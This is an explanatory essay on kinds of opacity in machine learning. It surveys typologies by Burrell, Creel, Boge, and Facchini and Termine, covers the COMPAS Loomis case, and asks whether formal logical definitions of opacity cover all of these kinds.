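# Kinds of opacity in machine learning, and whether formal definitions capture them all

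## What opacity means and how a definition of it can be tested

A machine learning system is opaque to a person or group who does not know or understand something that matters about how it works. Transparency is the absence of opacity. People often call an opaque system a "black box" because they can see its inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. When software rejects a credit application without explanation, an applicant who asks why wants a justification, and Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, traces the whole problem of opacity to this human practice of explaining and justifying decisions. Philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists have sorted opacity into kinds, and some have tried to define it in formal logic. It is hard to settle whether the definitions cover all the kinds, partly because "opaque", like "taller", is incomplete on its own and means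 little until someone specifies to whom the system is opaque and in what respect.

### A small trained model

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses the example of software that estimates how risky it would be for a bank to lend to someone. A toy version of it, with invented numbers, fits on a few lines. The bank has records of past applicants: their income, their age, and whether they repaid. These records are the training data. An engineer chooses a formula and leaves some of its numbers open:

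s = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × age

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The first line adds up a score and the second converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The numbers b, w₁ and w₂ are the parameters, which a learning procedure sets. It starts from arbitrary values, calculates a risk for every past applicant, measures how far these risks are from what the applicants did (this measure is the loss function), and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. After many rounds, the values barely change. Suppose they end at b = 3, w₁ = −0.03 with income in thousands of euros, and w₂ = −0.025 with age in years. The formula with these values is the trained model, and a new applicant's data are its input. For someone aged 30 who earns 30,000 euros, s = 3 − 0.9 − 0.75 = 1.35, and the output is a risk of 0.794. If the bank labels every output above 0.5 "high risk", it has a classifier,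 a model that sorts inputs under labels.

Anyone who remembers some school mathematics can understand this whole model. Each extra thousand euros of income lowers the score by 0.03, and income has no other effect. An artificial neural network computes many such weighted sums, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and feeds the results into a further layer of sums. The engineer still chooses the architecture, the learning procedure and the data but, as Zednik points out, not the final values of the parameters. Because the parameters interact, someone who knows every value may still be unable to say how a given input turns into a given output. Size makes this harder. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company published the model's parameters in October 2026. At one parameter a second, a reader would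 need more than 31,000 years to look at them all.

### To whom, about what, and when

Zednik holds that a system is opaque only to some agent, meaning a person or group with a role to play. In the case of the loan software, these agents need to know very different things. A bank teller has to know which fields to fill in and that the date of birth starts with the year, but doesn't need the values of w₁ and w₂. The employee who makes the decision has to know that 0.794 is a high risk. The applicant may want to know which facts about them counted, and past applicants may want to know which of their data the bank has kept for training. A regulator needs to find out whether the model treats a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. Only the engineer needs to know how the model computes its output from the input. So the toy model, with its three parameters, is transparent to the engineer but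 can be opaque to an applicant whom the bank tells nothing. Müller also treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and adds that a system can be opaque to experts as well as users, and in some cases to every possible expert.

What the agent does not know varies just as much. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine distinguish the training data, the machinery that learns from them and the resulting model, and point out that each can be opaque independently. A company may publish a trained model but withhold the data. It is also common for a trained model to be opaque when the training procedure is not. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), the way people train a deep network (one with many layers) is not mysterious, and students in a first course often program the procedure themselves, but nobody can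 survey everything that governs the trained network's behaviour.

Opacity also depends on the agent's purpose. Facchini and Termine report that neuroscientists who study vision find deep networks more transparent than models built from explicit rules, since a network shows how something built roughly like a brain could do the job. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a network and a simple decision tree equally opaque, because neither reveals the mechanism. Both cases are evidence against the view, common among computer scientists, that opacity is a built-in property of complicated models. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, keep part of that view. They hold that a deep network is objectively more opaque than a program of hand-written rules, although expertise also makes a difference. The two positions conflict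 less than they seem to, because calling one system more opaque than another makes sense when the agent and the question are the same for both. Mann and colleagues' comparison is plausible under that condition, if the question is how the program gets from input to output, but the neuroscientist and the biologist are asking different questions.

Opacity can also arise when a model changes over time. Suppose the bank retrains its model on last year's loans, and the form that scored 0.794 on Monday scores 0.61 on Tuesday. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, use the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot say why the same input now gives a different output. An employee who has learned over months how far to trust the scores is now relying on experience with the old model. The reason for the change may be unrecorded, or it may be in a document that nobody has time to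 read or that is too technical to help. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that telling users about every update would not solve the problem, because users would miss the few important notices among so many. Examiners face a related difficulty. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, observe that developers who retrain a model every few weeks or months may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

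Much of the later literature starts from a 2009 definition by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, which makes opacity relative to an agent and a time. On his account, a process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements. Which elements the agent must know depends on the word "relevant", which, as Zednik notes, Humphreys does not analyse further.

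### Lists of kinds and definitions

Most writers on opacity have sorted it into kinds. Páez (2025), in *Explainability of Algorithms*, lists two, technical complexity and deliberate hiding. Jenna Burrell's widely used 2016 list has three (secrecy, lack of skill and scale), and Mann and colleagues list eight. The longer lists do not simply add to the shorter ones. Mann and colleagues found that one earlier overview counts the division of labour among experts as a source of opacity but leaves out deliberate concealment, while others do the reverse.

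Unlike a list, a definition gives conditions that anyone can use to check any case, including one nobody has thought of yet. Mann and colleagues give a definition in passing, saying that an aspect of a computer system is opaque if there is some barrier to knowing or understanding it. The retrained loan model meets that condition, since the employee faces a barrier to understanding why the score changed, but the case has no entry of its own among their eight sources. With the list alone, people would have to argue over whether to broaden an existing entry or add a ninth.

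A single definition may not be able to do all this. Müller does not think we can assume that one theory will answer one overarching question about opacity, and Facchini and Termine call it a plural concept with many forms. They may be right, and the way to find out is to test existing definitions against the forms of opacity that people have recognised.

The outcome matters outside philosophy because a remedy has to fit the cause. Mann and colleagues therefore suggest remedies for each source of opacity they identify. For concealment, they suggest disclosure laws, open-source software, reverse engineering and whistle-blowing. For lack of skill, they suggest education or explanations written for lay people, and for complexity, deliberate simplification. They also sketch an order of diagnosis, in which an investigator first asks whether someone is hiding the system on purpose and, if not, whether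 the relevant experts understand it. If the experts do, the problem is probably that lay people lack skill, knowledge or tools. If they do not, the investigator has to look at causes that also affect experts, such as complexity.

A remedy aimed at the wrong kind of opacity changes little. In January 2026 the social network X published code for the feed it shows its users, and its owner, Elon Musk, presented this as a gain in transparency. Researchers disagreed. They found that the release did not offer transparency that would help anyone understand how X works, Engadget reported in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, an analysis from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, points to one reason. Earlier versions of the code showed that the system gave preference to Musk's own posts. The newer version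 leaves the selection to a trained model, so any such preference is now part of what the model has learned. Publishing the code lets people read it but does not make the model's billion parameters understandable. Publishing the parameters would not do so either, as the Mistral release shows on a larger scale.

### Three tests for a definition

Philosophers typically judge a definition meant to fit existing usage by looking for counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls such a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. "Humans are laughing animals" is not even extensionally adequate. A counterexample to a definition of opacity can be an opaque system that the definition excludes, or a system with nothing relevant hidden that it includes. The two failures are worth distinguishing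 because fixing one tends to cause the other.

A definition has coverage if every recognised form of opacity satisfies it. Testing for coverage requires a list of these forms, and the literature as a whole describes about nine: concealment, missing skill, scale, representations foreign to human thinking, an untraceable training history, an unclear link between model and world, dependence on other people's expertise (including expertise since lost), missing tools or resources, and change over time. For example, defining an opaque system as one whose owner withholds the code covers concealment but misses nearly all the other forms, because a network with a trillion published parameters would count as transparent.

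Widening the condition, for example to "the agent does not know every fact about the system", makes everything on the checklist count as opaque. But it also makes the toy loan model opaque to the engineer who built it, if that engineer cannot name the building where the server stands. This is a false alarm, a case that counts as opaque under a definition although nothing relevant is hidden from the agent. Müller says that people do not ask for full transparency, only for justification to an extent that grows with the stakes. To avoid false alarms, a definition has to respect this limit somehow.

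The remaining test is separation, which means that different forms of opacity should get different formal descriptions. The encyclopedia's standards do not require this, and a definition could fit every case without it. For example, "the agent lacks knowledge of something that matters" may well be true of all opaque systems and of no others, but it describes them all alike. Separation matters because different forms of opacity need different remedies. Suppose one bank hides a three-parameter model and another publishes a model with a trillion parameters. At both banks, applicants don't know how the decision was made. The first bank could fix this by publishing its formula, but the second has already published its model. If a definition describes both cases the same way, a regulator cannot use it to choose between ordering disclosure and ordering a simpler model.

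A definition of opacity can be defensible even if it fails to fit some uses of the word. The encyclopedia describes a kind of definition called an explication, which keeps a word's central uses and stipulates the rest because the result is useful. For example, mathematicians define an ordered pair as a certain set of sets, and they accept the odd consequences because the pair still behaves as a pair should. A definition of opacity could likewise leave out a marginal form. How much it can leave out depends on its purpose, and a definition meant to guide regulators could hardly omit opacity that comes from secrecy or scale.

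### Two meanings of "complete"

When people ask whether a definition of opacity is complete, they sometimes mean whether it covers every form of opacity. A definition that counts secret code, an untrained user and an unreadably large network as cases of opacity covers those three forms. Logicians instead call a logic deductively complete if its axioms and rules can prove every formula that is true in all its models. A model here is a mathematical structure that settles which formulas are true, not a trained system. Ordinary propositional logic is deductively complete because it can prove every formula that holds whatever the truth values of its letters, such as "p or not p".

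The confusion is a real risk because the best-developed formal definition of opacity borrows from evidence logic, a family of logics for reasoning about what an agent's evidence supports. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (2013) contains completeness theorems for logics of this family. These theorems guarantee that the axioms miss no logical truth, but not that a formula labeled "opaque" picks out the opaque systems. For example, suppose a deductively complete logic can express "the agent knows the input", and we introduce "opaque" as an abbreviation for "the agent does not know the input". The logic remains complete, since an abbreviation adds nothing to prove, but the definition misses every system whose input the agent knows and whose workings are a mystery. Conversely, a definition could fit every case of opacity and be stated in a language for which no complete set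 of axioms exists.

*Reasoning about algorithmic opacity* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2022) introduced the definition on which an algorithm is opaque to an agent who lacks justification for its input, its procedure or its output. According to Kubyshkina and Petrolo, this makes the vast majority of the algorithms that people deal with every day opaque, which may be correct or may be a sign that the definition counts some algorithms as opaque when they are not. The paper ends by leaving both kinds of completeness for later work. One task was to compare the definition with Burrell's forms and others in the literature, to see whether it is "general enough to encompass all possible forms of opacity". The other was to set up a system of axioms and prove it complete. *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2023) rebuilt the logic so that it could describe classifiers,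 added typologies to the list for comparison, and postponed both tasks again.

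## Secrecy, lack of skill and scale

Most later lists of kinds of opacity start from the one in sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. Burrell calls software that sorts messages and people, such as spam filters and credit scoring, opaque because those who receive a decision rarely have any concrete idea how or why the software reached it. She identifies three possible causes: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the character of machine learning algorithms together with the scale at which they have to run to be useful.

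When a system is opaque because of secrecy, its owner may understand it well, but outsiders do not. The philosopher John Danaher discusses Burrell's list in *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, and gives two usual reasons for secrecy. A company wants to keep a valuable algorithm from its rivals, or it fears that people who know the rules will game them. Google has both reasons to keep its search ranking secret. Burrell also cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's suspicion that some secrecy hides discrimination or evasion of regulations. She proposes opening the code to scrutiny, by law if necessary. If publishing the code would help people game the system, an independent auditor could inspect it and keep the details confidential.

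Technical illiteracy makes code opaque even to people who have access to it. Code follows strict logical rules and must be more exact than ordinary language, so reading it is a specialist skill. Burrell suggests teaching more people to program and training journalists to explain algorithms to the public. Both remedies are too slow to help someone contest a bank's recent decision to turn them down.

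The remaining form affects experts as well. Some of it comes from ordinary software engineering, since large systems consist of many modules that different teams wrote. But Burrell thinks machine learning adds a deeper difficulty, because a learning procedure looks for whatever settings make the predictions accurate, whether or not a person could follow them. Her remedies here are more modest. Developers could cut the number of features a model uses, or show users part of the reason for a decision, as Gmail does for messages in the spam folder. They could also keep machine learning out of some critical areas. Danaher sees no way to deal with this form except to redesign the system.

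### The digit reader and the spam filter

Burrell illustrates this last form with two small classifiers of the kind students program in a first course. One is a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its input is a scanned digit, represented as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the hidden layer (the layer between input and output) computes a weighted sum of these numbers. Ten output units, one for each digit, combine the hidden units' results in the same way, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest output.

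Burrell displays the weights of the hidden units as small images, in which light and dark patches mark the pixels that matter for each unit. The patches do not depict the parts by which a person would probably tell a 7 from a 9, such as a horizontal bar, a closed loop or a slanting line. Nothing in the training procedure favours dividing the task among the units in a way that people would recognise.

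Someone who has all the weights can work out the network's answer for any image by hand, and calculate how the outputs would change if one pixel were darker. But they cannot say in words what a given hidden unit detects, or which feature of a badly written 4 made the network read it as a 9. The number of parameters hardly explains this. A network with 400 pixels, 25 hidden units and ten outputs, a common size in teaching, has 401 × 25 + 26 × 10 = 10,285 parameters, including one extra number for each unit, like the *b* in the loan model. At one parameter a second, a reader would finish in under three hours.

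Burrell's spam filter has no hidden layer. It learns from emails that people have already sorted, notes which words from a fixed list occur in each message, and gives every word a weight. If the weights of the words in a new message add up to more than a threshold, the filter classifies the message as spam. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.5 and the weights are 0.4 for "our", 0.3 for "transfer" and −0.4 for "meeting". A message containing "our" and "transfer" scores 0.7 and counts as spam. If its sender adds "meeting", it scores 0.3 and gets through.

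Burrell's example of a message is the "Nigerian 419" letter, a fraud in which a stranger promises a share of a fortune and then asks for money up front. People recognise it by its story. The filter ignores word order, so it treats "the bank paid the customer" and "the customer paid the bank" as the same message, and some of the words it counts towards spam are ordinary. Someone who reads the weights can state exactly how much each word contributed to pushing a letter over the threshold, but that explanation contains nothing about fraud.

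The filter is a less convincing example of opacity than the digit reader. It is a weighted sum like the toy loan model, with more terms. In the loan model, each year of age lowers the score by 0.025, and that number doesn't correspond to a reason a person would give either. If a mismatch with human reasons were enough for opacity, the loan model would be opaque to the engineer who built it, which seems wrong. The filter's weights don't justify its verdict. A sender whose honest email disappeared may want only that justification, but an engineer doesn't need it to understand how the filter works.

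### A secret score

COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely people are to commit further crimes, is the best-known case of secrecy. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce scores from one to ten. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the calculation as a trade secret. Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, received high scores for all three kinds of risk that COMPAS measures. The judge cited the scores when he ruled out probation, and Loomis got six years in prison, as Chesterman recounts in *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020). Loomis appealed, partly because the secrecy kept him from checking whether his scores were accurate.

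The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld the sentence and distinguished between what the company had hidden and what it had disclosed. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, such as 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. Users could also read in a published guide that the scores rest largely on criminal history. But Loomis could not see how the tool weighed the answers. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

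Like Loomis, the judges did not know how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called her court's lack of understanding "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides about COMPAS and got few answers. Northpointe then asked to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, and the court refused, over Abrahamson's dissent. The brief might not have revealed the formula, but it offered some of the information the judges lacked, so Burrell's category of secrecy does not describe their situation very well.

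The court allowed further use of COMPAS on condition that judges receive four warnings, only one of which concerns secrecy. The others are that no completed study had checked the scores against a Wisconsin population, that studies had raised the question of whether such tools rate too many minority offenders as high risk, and that the tools need constant monitoring as populations change. Publishing the formula would have made these three matters easier to investigate but would not have settled them. Warnings are also weaker than either of Burrell's remedies, disclosure or an auditor, because judges learn from them that something is hidden but it remains hidden.

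Outsiders could not know whether the hidden formula was complicated, but researchers could study whether it needed to be. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model with four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests just as well as COMPAS. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) looked for the best short list of if-then rules. Their algorithm minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, for example, another rule is worth adding only if it removes more than one error per hundred people. The algorithm discards an unfinished list as soon as it can prove that no way of finishing it would beat the best list found so far. When no candidates are left, the remaining list is provably the best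 possible rule list on the training data by this measure.

A list built from records in Broward County, Florida, has three rules. It predicts a new offence within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no new offence for everyone else. The list was right about 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS about 66.0 per cent. Anyone can apply the list and explain its prediction in one sentence.

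These results undermine the idea that good predictions required a black box, but they don't show how COMPAS produced its scores. Angelino and colleagues matched its accuracy without reconstructing those scores, and models with similar accuracy can disagree about many people. Two yes-or-no models disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so models with error rates of 33.5 and 34 per cent could disagree about as many as 67.5 per cent of people, if they never erred on the same person. Loomis therefore could not have learned from Angelino and colleagues' rules why he got his score. While a system is secret, outsiders may be unable to tell whether an expert could understand it if it were disclosed, so Burrell's first form of opacity can hide whether her third is also present.

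### A model with nothing withheld

Most of the language models that people call open are only partly so, and many keep some of Burrell's secrecy. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 releases, classed 27 as open in their weights only and 14 as also giving substantial access to training code and data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined a different sample of 16 notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for the training data. Some recent models are more open. The Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) has public code, and all its training datasets are available for download. The American institute Ai2 released *Olmo 3* in November 2025 with its weights, code and data, and promised that users could trace the model's behaviour back to the data and training decisions behind it.

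The newest example is Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, which presents five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Along with the data and code, Ai2 released 1,707 checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training, so that researchers can study when an ability appears. Reading the smallest model at one parameter a second would take almost nine years. That model's main training run used at least 423 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take nearly 2,700 years to read at five a second without sleeping.

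Nobody is hiding anything here, and a machine learning engineer has the technical skill, so on Burrell's typology that engineer faces only the opacity that comes from the algorithm and its scale. Most other people also face the opacity that comes from lacking technical skill. This classification seems right, but in the autumn of 2026 researchers began to argue about how far the remaining opacity goes.

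Researchers had usually thought that single neurons, the units of a network, mix unrelated concepts and so make no sense on their own. For instance, a neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence and can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. In the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

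Measurements published in November support Cammarata on single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about one per cent of sampled cases or fewer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them were related to that fact. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also presents neurons as predictable units that a short description can capture.

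A model's size can also make it hard to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a test of 23 open models, some of them from Ai2's OLMo family. For each token, the test kept only the most active neurons and switched off the rest, to find how many had to stay on for the predictions to remain almost as good. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number grew about twentyfold. So even if every neuron had a plain meaning, an engineer would have to follow more of them at once to learn why a larger model chose a word.

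This matters for Burrell's typology because her third form of opacity combines two problems that can occur separately. The digit reader has few numbers, but they don't correspond to anything a person would look for. If Cammarata is right about language models, their parts do correspond to things people can name, but there are too many of them. Better descriptions of neurons would help with the digit reader's foreign representations but would do much less about the quantity, which calls for a smaller model or tools that follow thousands of neurons for a person.

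### Overlap and the principle of division

Burrell's three forms of opacity can occur alone or together. A bank can keep the three-parameter loan model secret, or publish it to customers who cannot read a formula, and an engineer can fail to understand a fully open language model. All three forms can occur in a large email provider's spam filter. The provider keeps the filter secret from spammers, most users could not read the code even if it were public, and the provider's own staff may not understand the learned part. It therefore makes more sense to treat the forms as barriers between an agent and a system than as classes of systems. Removing one barrier may expose another, as happened when X published its code.

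A stricter complaint is that the division uses no single criterion. Traditional logic requires one throughout, as when one sorts triangles by the lengths of their sides. Burrell's secrecy concerns somebody's motive, illiteracy concerns the agent's abilities, and scale concerns the system. Danaher's names for them, intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity, make the change of criterion easy to see.

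The complaint matters because people sort the same cases differently. One example is a large program without any machine learning that many teams have patched over the years. Danaher calls this intrinsic opacity, since even experts struggle to untangle the program. Chesterman, who also has three kinds of opacity (proprietary, complex and natural), classes systems that different people have added to over time as complex, because specialists can in principle explain them. The disagreement is about how much effort an expert may spend before we attribute the opacity to the system itself.

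Chesterman comes closer to a single principle, since one can sort the kinds by what it takes to get an explanation. A court order is enough for proprietary opacity and an expert for complex opacity, while natural opacity may need new forms of explanation or a decision not to use a machine. One could put Burrell's three forms on a similar scale by asking who can understand the system: someone who will not tell, someone with skills that the agent lacks, or nobody. The third form would then depend on the tools available at the time, so the November findings about neurons could move a model from "nobody" to "experts" without any change to the model.

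Even with this repair, the list is incomplete. In Loomis's case, no one knew how well the scores fitted people in Wisconsin because no one had finished the study. There was nothing to disclose, and neither the size of the formula nor how it was developed caused the problem. Several later lists add entries for such cases. Now suppose Northpointe had lost its records of the formula instead of withholding them. Loomis would have known just as little, but a court order would have achieved nothing. A definition based only on what Loomis knows ignores motive and describes both cases the same way, so it fails the test of separation.

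## Typologies by what is hidden: levels, training, meaning and the link to the world

Several philosophers classify opacity by what the agent doesn't know, and treat the reason for not knowing it as a separate matter. For example, Loomis lacks the same knowledge whether Northpointe withholds its formula or has lost it. These classifications are more uniform than Burrell's. But there are many ways to divide up what someone can fail to know about a system, and these philosophers disagree about where to draw the lines.

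### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* covers only the opacity that competent people with full access still face, leaving out secrecy and users' lack of skill. Such people may not know which algorithm a program carries out, how the code carries it out, or what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. Creel calls knowledge of these three things functional, structural and run transparency, respectively. She takes an algorithm to be an abstract procedure that programmers can write in many languages and ways, so someone can know the algorithm without knowing how the parts of the program work together.

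In the toy loan model, the algorithm is the formula. Suppose a 30-year-old applicant earns 30,900 euros. The program converts euros into thousands, and some programming languages drop the remainder when they divide whole numbers. In such a language, the program would use 30 instead of 30.9 and report a risk of 0.794, when the formula gives 0.790. The answer looks reasonable, so nobody checks it. The engineer has functional but not structural transparency.

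Creel's examples of such silent errors come from scientific software. Python has ready-made integration functions that accept many types of data and return a number even when they aren't doing the calculation the programmer expects. Programmers won't find the mistake by rereading their own code, because it lies in a mismatch between their expectations and a function somebody else wrote. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey found errors of this kind, which nobody in the field had known about, when they calculated the same model with two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results.

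A program can also go wrong when the algorithm and the code are both correct. Cosmic rays sometimes flip a bit in the electronics of telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. If this happened to the bit worth 64 in our applicant's age, the loan program would take them to be 94. At an income of 30,000 euros, the calculated risk would fall from 0.794 to 0.438, and the bank would no longer label them "high risk". Someone who studied only the formula and the code would never find the cause. The balloon teams use special circuits that detect and repair many such flips.

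Creel's main example of a missing algorithm is a climate model. Modellers assemble it from smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and where these don't fit together they add patches known as kludges. A kludge makes the program work, but no theory of the climate explains why it is there. After enough kludges, the official description may no longer match the algorithm the program carries out. This example is less clean than the others because Creel thinks the size and piecemeal growth of such models also make their code opaque. Burrell's digit reader is a better case. Its code is short and anyone can follow a run step by step, but nobody can say what rule it uses to tell a 4 from a 9. Creel says the same of neural networks in general.

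Creel claims that a person can have any of the three transparencies without the others. The loan examples support part of this, since the engineer knows the algorithm but not the code in one case, and not the run in the other. It is less clear that anyone could have structural transparency alone, because if it means knowing how the code realises an algorithm, it seems to include knowing the algorithm. Creel argues, against Humphreys, that stepping through a program doesn't reveal its algorithm. This is true, but she also says that being able to do so is only a partial form of structural transparency. Her claim therefore holds if structural transparency means being able to follow the program's steps, but not if it means understanding how they produce the result. Anyone formalising her typology would have to pick one of these meanings.

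A different problem is that Creel puts too much into the run level. She includes bias in scores that predict reoffending. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same offences, the number of earlier arrests is a skewed measure, and neither the algorithm nor the code shows this. She also includes a finding by Google researchers, who had an image classifier generate pictures of the features it used to recognise dumbbells. The pictures contained arms, probably because the training photos rarely showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Both examples concern where the data came from. A typology meant to guide remedies should separate them from hardware faults such as a flipped bit, which spoils one run. Skewed data affects every run and calls for different data rather than better hardware.

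### How a network learned and what it learned

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge argued that the opacity of deep learning has two dimensions. People may not know how a network changed in response to its data during training, and they may not know what it learned from the data that made its predictions succeed. Boge thinks that ignorance of how a network learned is much like the opacity of any complicated computer simulation. He argues that ignorance of what it learned has no counterpart in simulations, because modellers build a simulation from concepts that describe its subject, whereas a network's parameters are fitted automatically.

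His main example is from particle physics. Detectors record the tracks of particles, and physicists use the tracks to calculate further quantities, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching the detector. In 2014 Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on simulated collisions to pick out those in which a new particle had appeared. The simpler classifiers depended heavily on the quantities physicists had calculated. The deep network did better than the others even with only the more basic measurements, and improved little when the calculated quantities were added. It had evidently extracted the same information by itself, but its accuracy alone didn't reveal what that information was.

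In 2018, Chang and colleagues published a way to find out what information a network uses. They reweighted simulated collisions until every value of a chosen quantity was equally common, which removed the information that quantity carried, and then checked how much worse the network did. For one version of a hypothetical particle, removing the mass made the network useless. For another version, the network kept some of its ability until they also removed a quantity that depends on the angles at which particles fly off, after which it could only guess. These results show what the network used without tracing how its parameters changed in training.

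A 2017 study by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby did the reverse. They tracked how much information each layer of a network carried about the input and about the correct answer during training. The layers gained information about the answer early in training and lost information about the input later. Other researchers have since found that this pattern depends on the non-linear function in the network, but that doesn't matter for Boge's purposes. The inputs were patterns of dots on a sphere, which could have stood for anything, so the study addressed how the network learned but not what it learned.

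Boge concludes that the two dimensions are independent because researchers can address each with variables that are irrelevant to the other. This shows only that people can investigate one question while ignoring the other. Ordinary cases show that someone can also know one answer without the other. A bank that buys the loan formula without any training records knows what the model learned (higher income and age go with lower risk) but not how the model learned it. A student who programs the digit reader knows the learning procedure but not what the hidden units ended up detecting. Søgaard's later distinction between training-opacity and inference-opacity is similar but not identical to Boge's.

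The physicists in these studies had an advantage, since they worked with simulated data and already had names for the quantities that mattered. Boge worries that in a real discovery, a network grouping unlabeled data might pick out a phenomenon for which physics has no concept yet, and nobody would know which quantity to remove. Disclosure and technical skill would not supply the missing concept.

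### Access, meaning and the link to the world

Facchini and Termine argue that Burrell and Creel focus on a system's inner workings and neglect what matters to people outside computing. They propose a taxonomy of access, semantic and link opacity.

Access opacity means that an agent cannot find out enough about the parts of a system, and what each part does, to explain, predict and control its behaviour. It can affect the training data, the machinery that learns from them or the resulting model. Burrell's three forms of opacity are causes of access opacity. Training data can be inaccessible even when nobody withholds them. If a system learns on the open web or while driving, reconstructing what influenced it is practically impossible. Engineers also convert raw data into a form that suits the network, often irreversibly, and the result may make no sense to anyone.

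Facchini and Termine use five levels for the learning machinery and the model, where Creel uses three. The five levels run from a general description of what the system computes down to its execution on hardware. A biologist who only wants predictions about cancer may need only the general description, while a computer scientist who has to check the system's reliability may need all five. The system is opaque to an agent who cannot access the levels their purpose requires.

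An agent can have every number in a model and still not know what the numbers stand for. This semantic opacity can concern the content a system stores (content opacity) or the steps it uses to process that content (inferential opacity). In a program of hand-written rules, the symbol "income" refers to income because the program's author decided it does. According to Facchini and Termine, the parameters of a deep network have no such standard interpretation and are merely the values that made its errors small. Semantic opacity also arises when an interpretation exists but the agent cannot understand it, or when the interpretation does not suit the context.

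Link opacity occurs when scientists use a system to model some phenomenon but cannot learn enough from it about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind that phenomenon. To explain the causal form, Facchini and Termine borrow three questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: what if I see salt in the water, what if I add salt, and what if I had added salt? Data on correlations can answer only the first. For example, the bank can learn from the loan model that people with higher incomes default less often, but not whether a pay rise would make a given applicant more likely to repay. Laws are difficult when they involve things that cannot be observed. A system could learn from measurements that a gas expands when it is heated, but Gauss's law relates electric charge to a field that nobody can observe and that physicists had to postulate.

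Link opacity can occur without the other forms, as in the first section's example of a molecular biologist for whom a decision tree is as opaque as a deep network. Suppose the tree predicts a disease if mutation A is present and mutation B is absent. Every symbol in the tree has a meaning and every step is clear, but the biologist can't learn from it which proteins the mutations alter or how those changes affect a cell.

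One could object that link opacity is a false alarm here, because nothing about the tree is hidden and the biologist simply doesn't know enough about cells. Facchini and Termine avoid the most serious false alarms by restricting link opacity to systems that serve as models of a phenomenon. A thermometer doesn't count as opaque for failing to reveal the cause of a fever unless someone uses it as a model of fever. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, also recognises a problem with the link to the world. She calls it external opacity, and it concerns how well scientists have validated a model against the world. She argues that the standard they must meet rises with the risks of being wrong. A definition that considers only inner workings can leave this form out, but whoever proposes it should say so and give a reason.

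The category holds up better than Facchini and Termine's explanation for it. They held that machine learning systems cannot propose causes or mechanisms because the systems have no imagination and cannot form hypotheses that go beyond the data. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues reported that AI research agents had experimented on a language model's neurons and written descriptions of what the neurons do, which is mechanistic science on a small scale. But a classifier that has learned only to predict disease from genomes still provides no mechanism.

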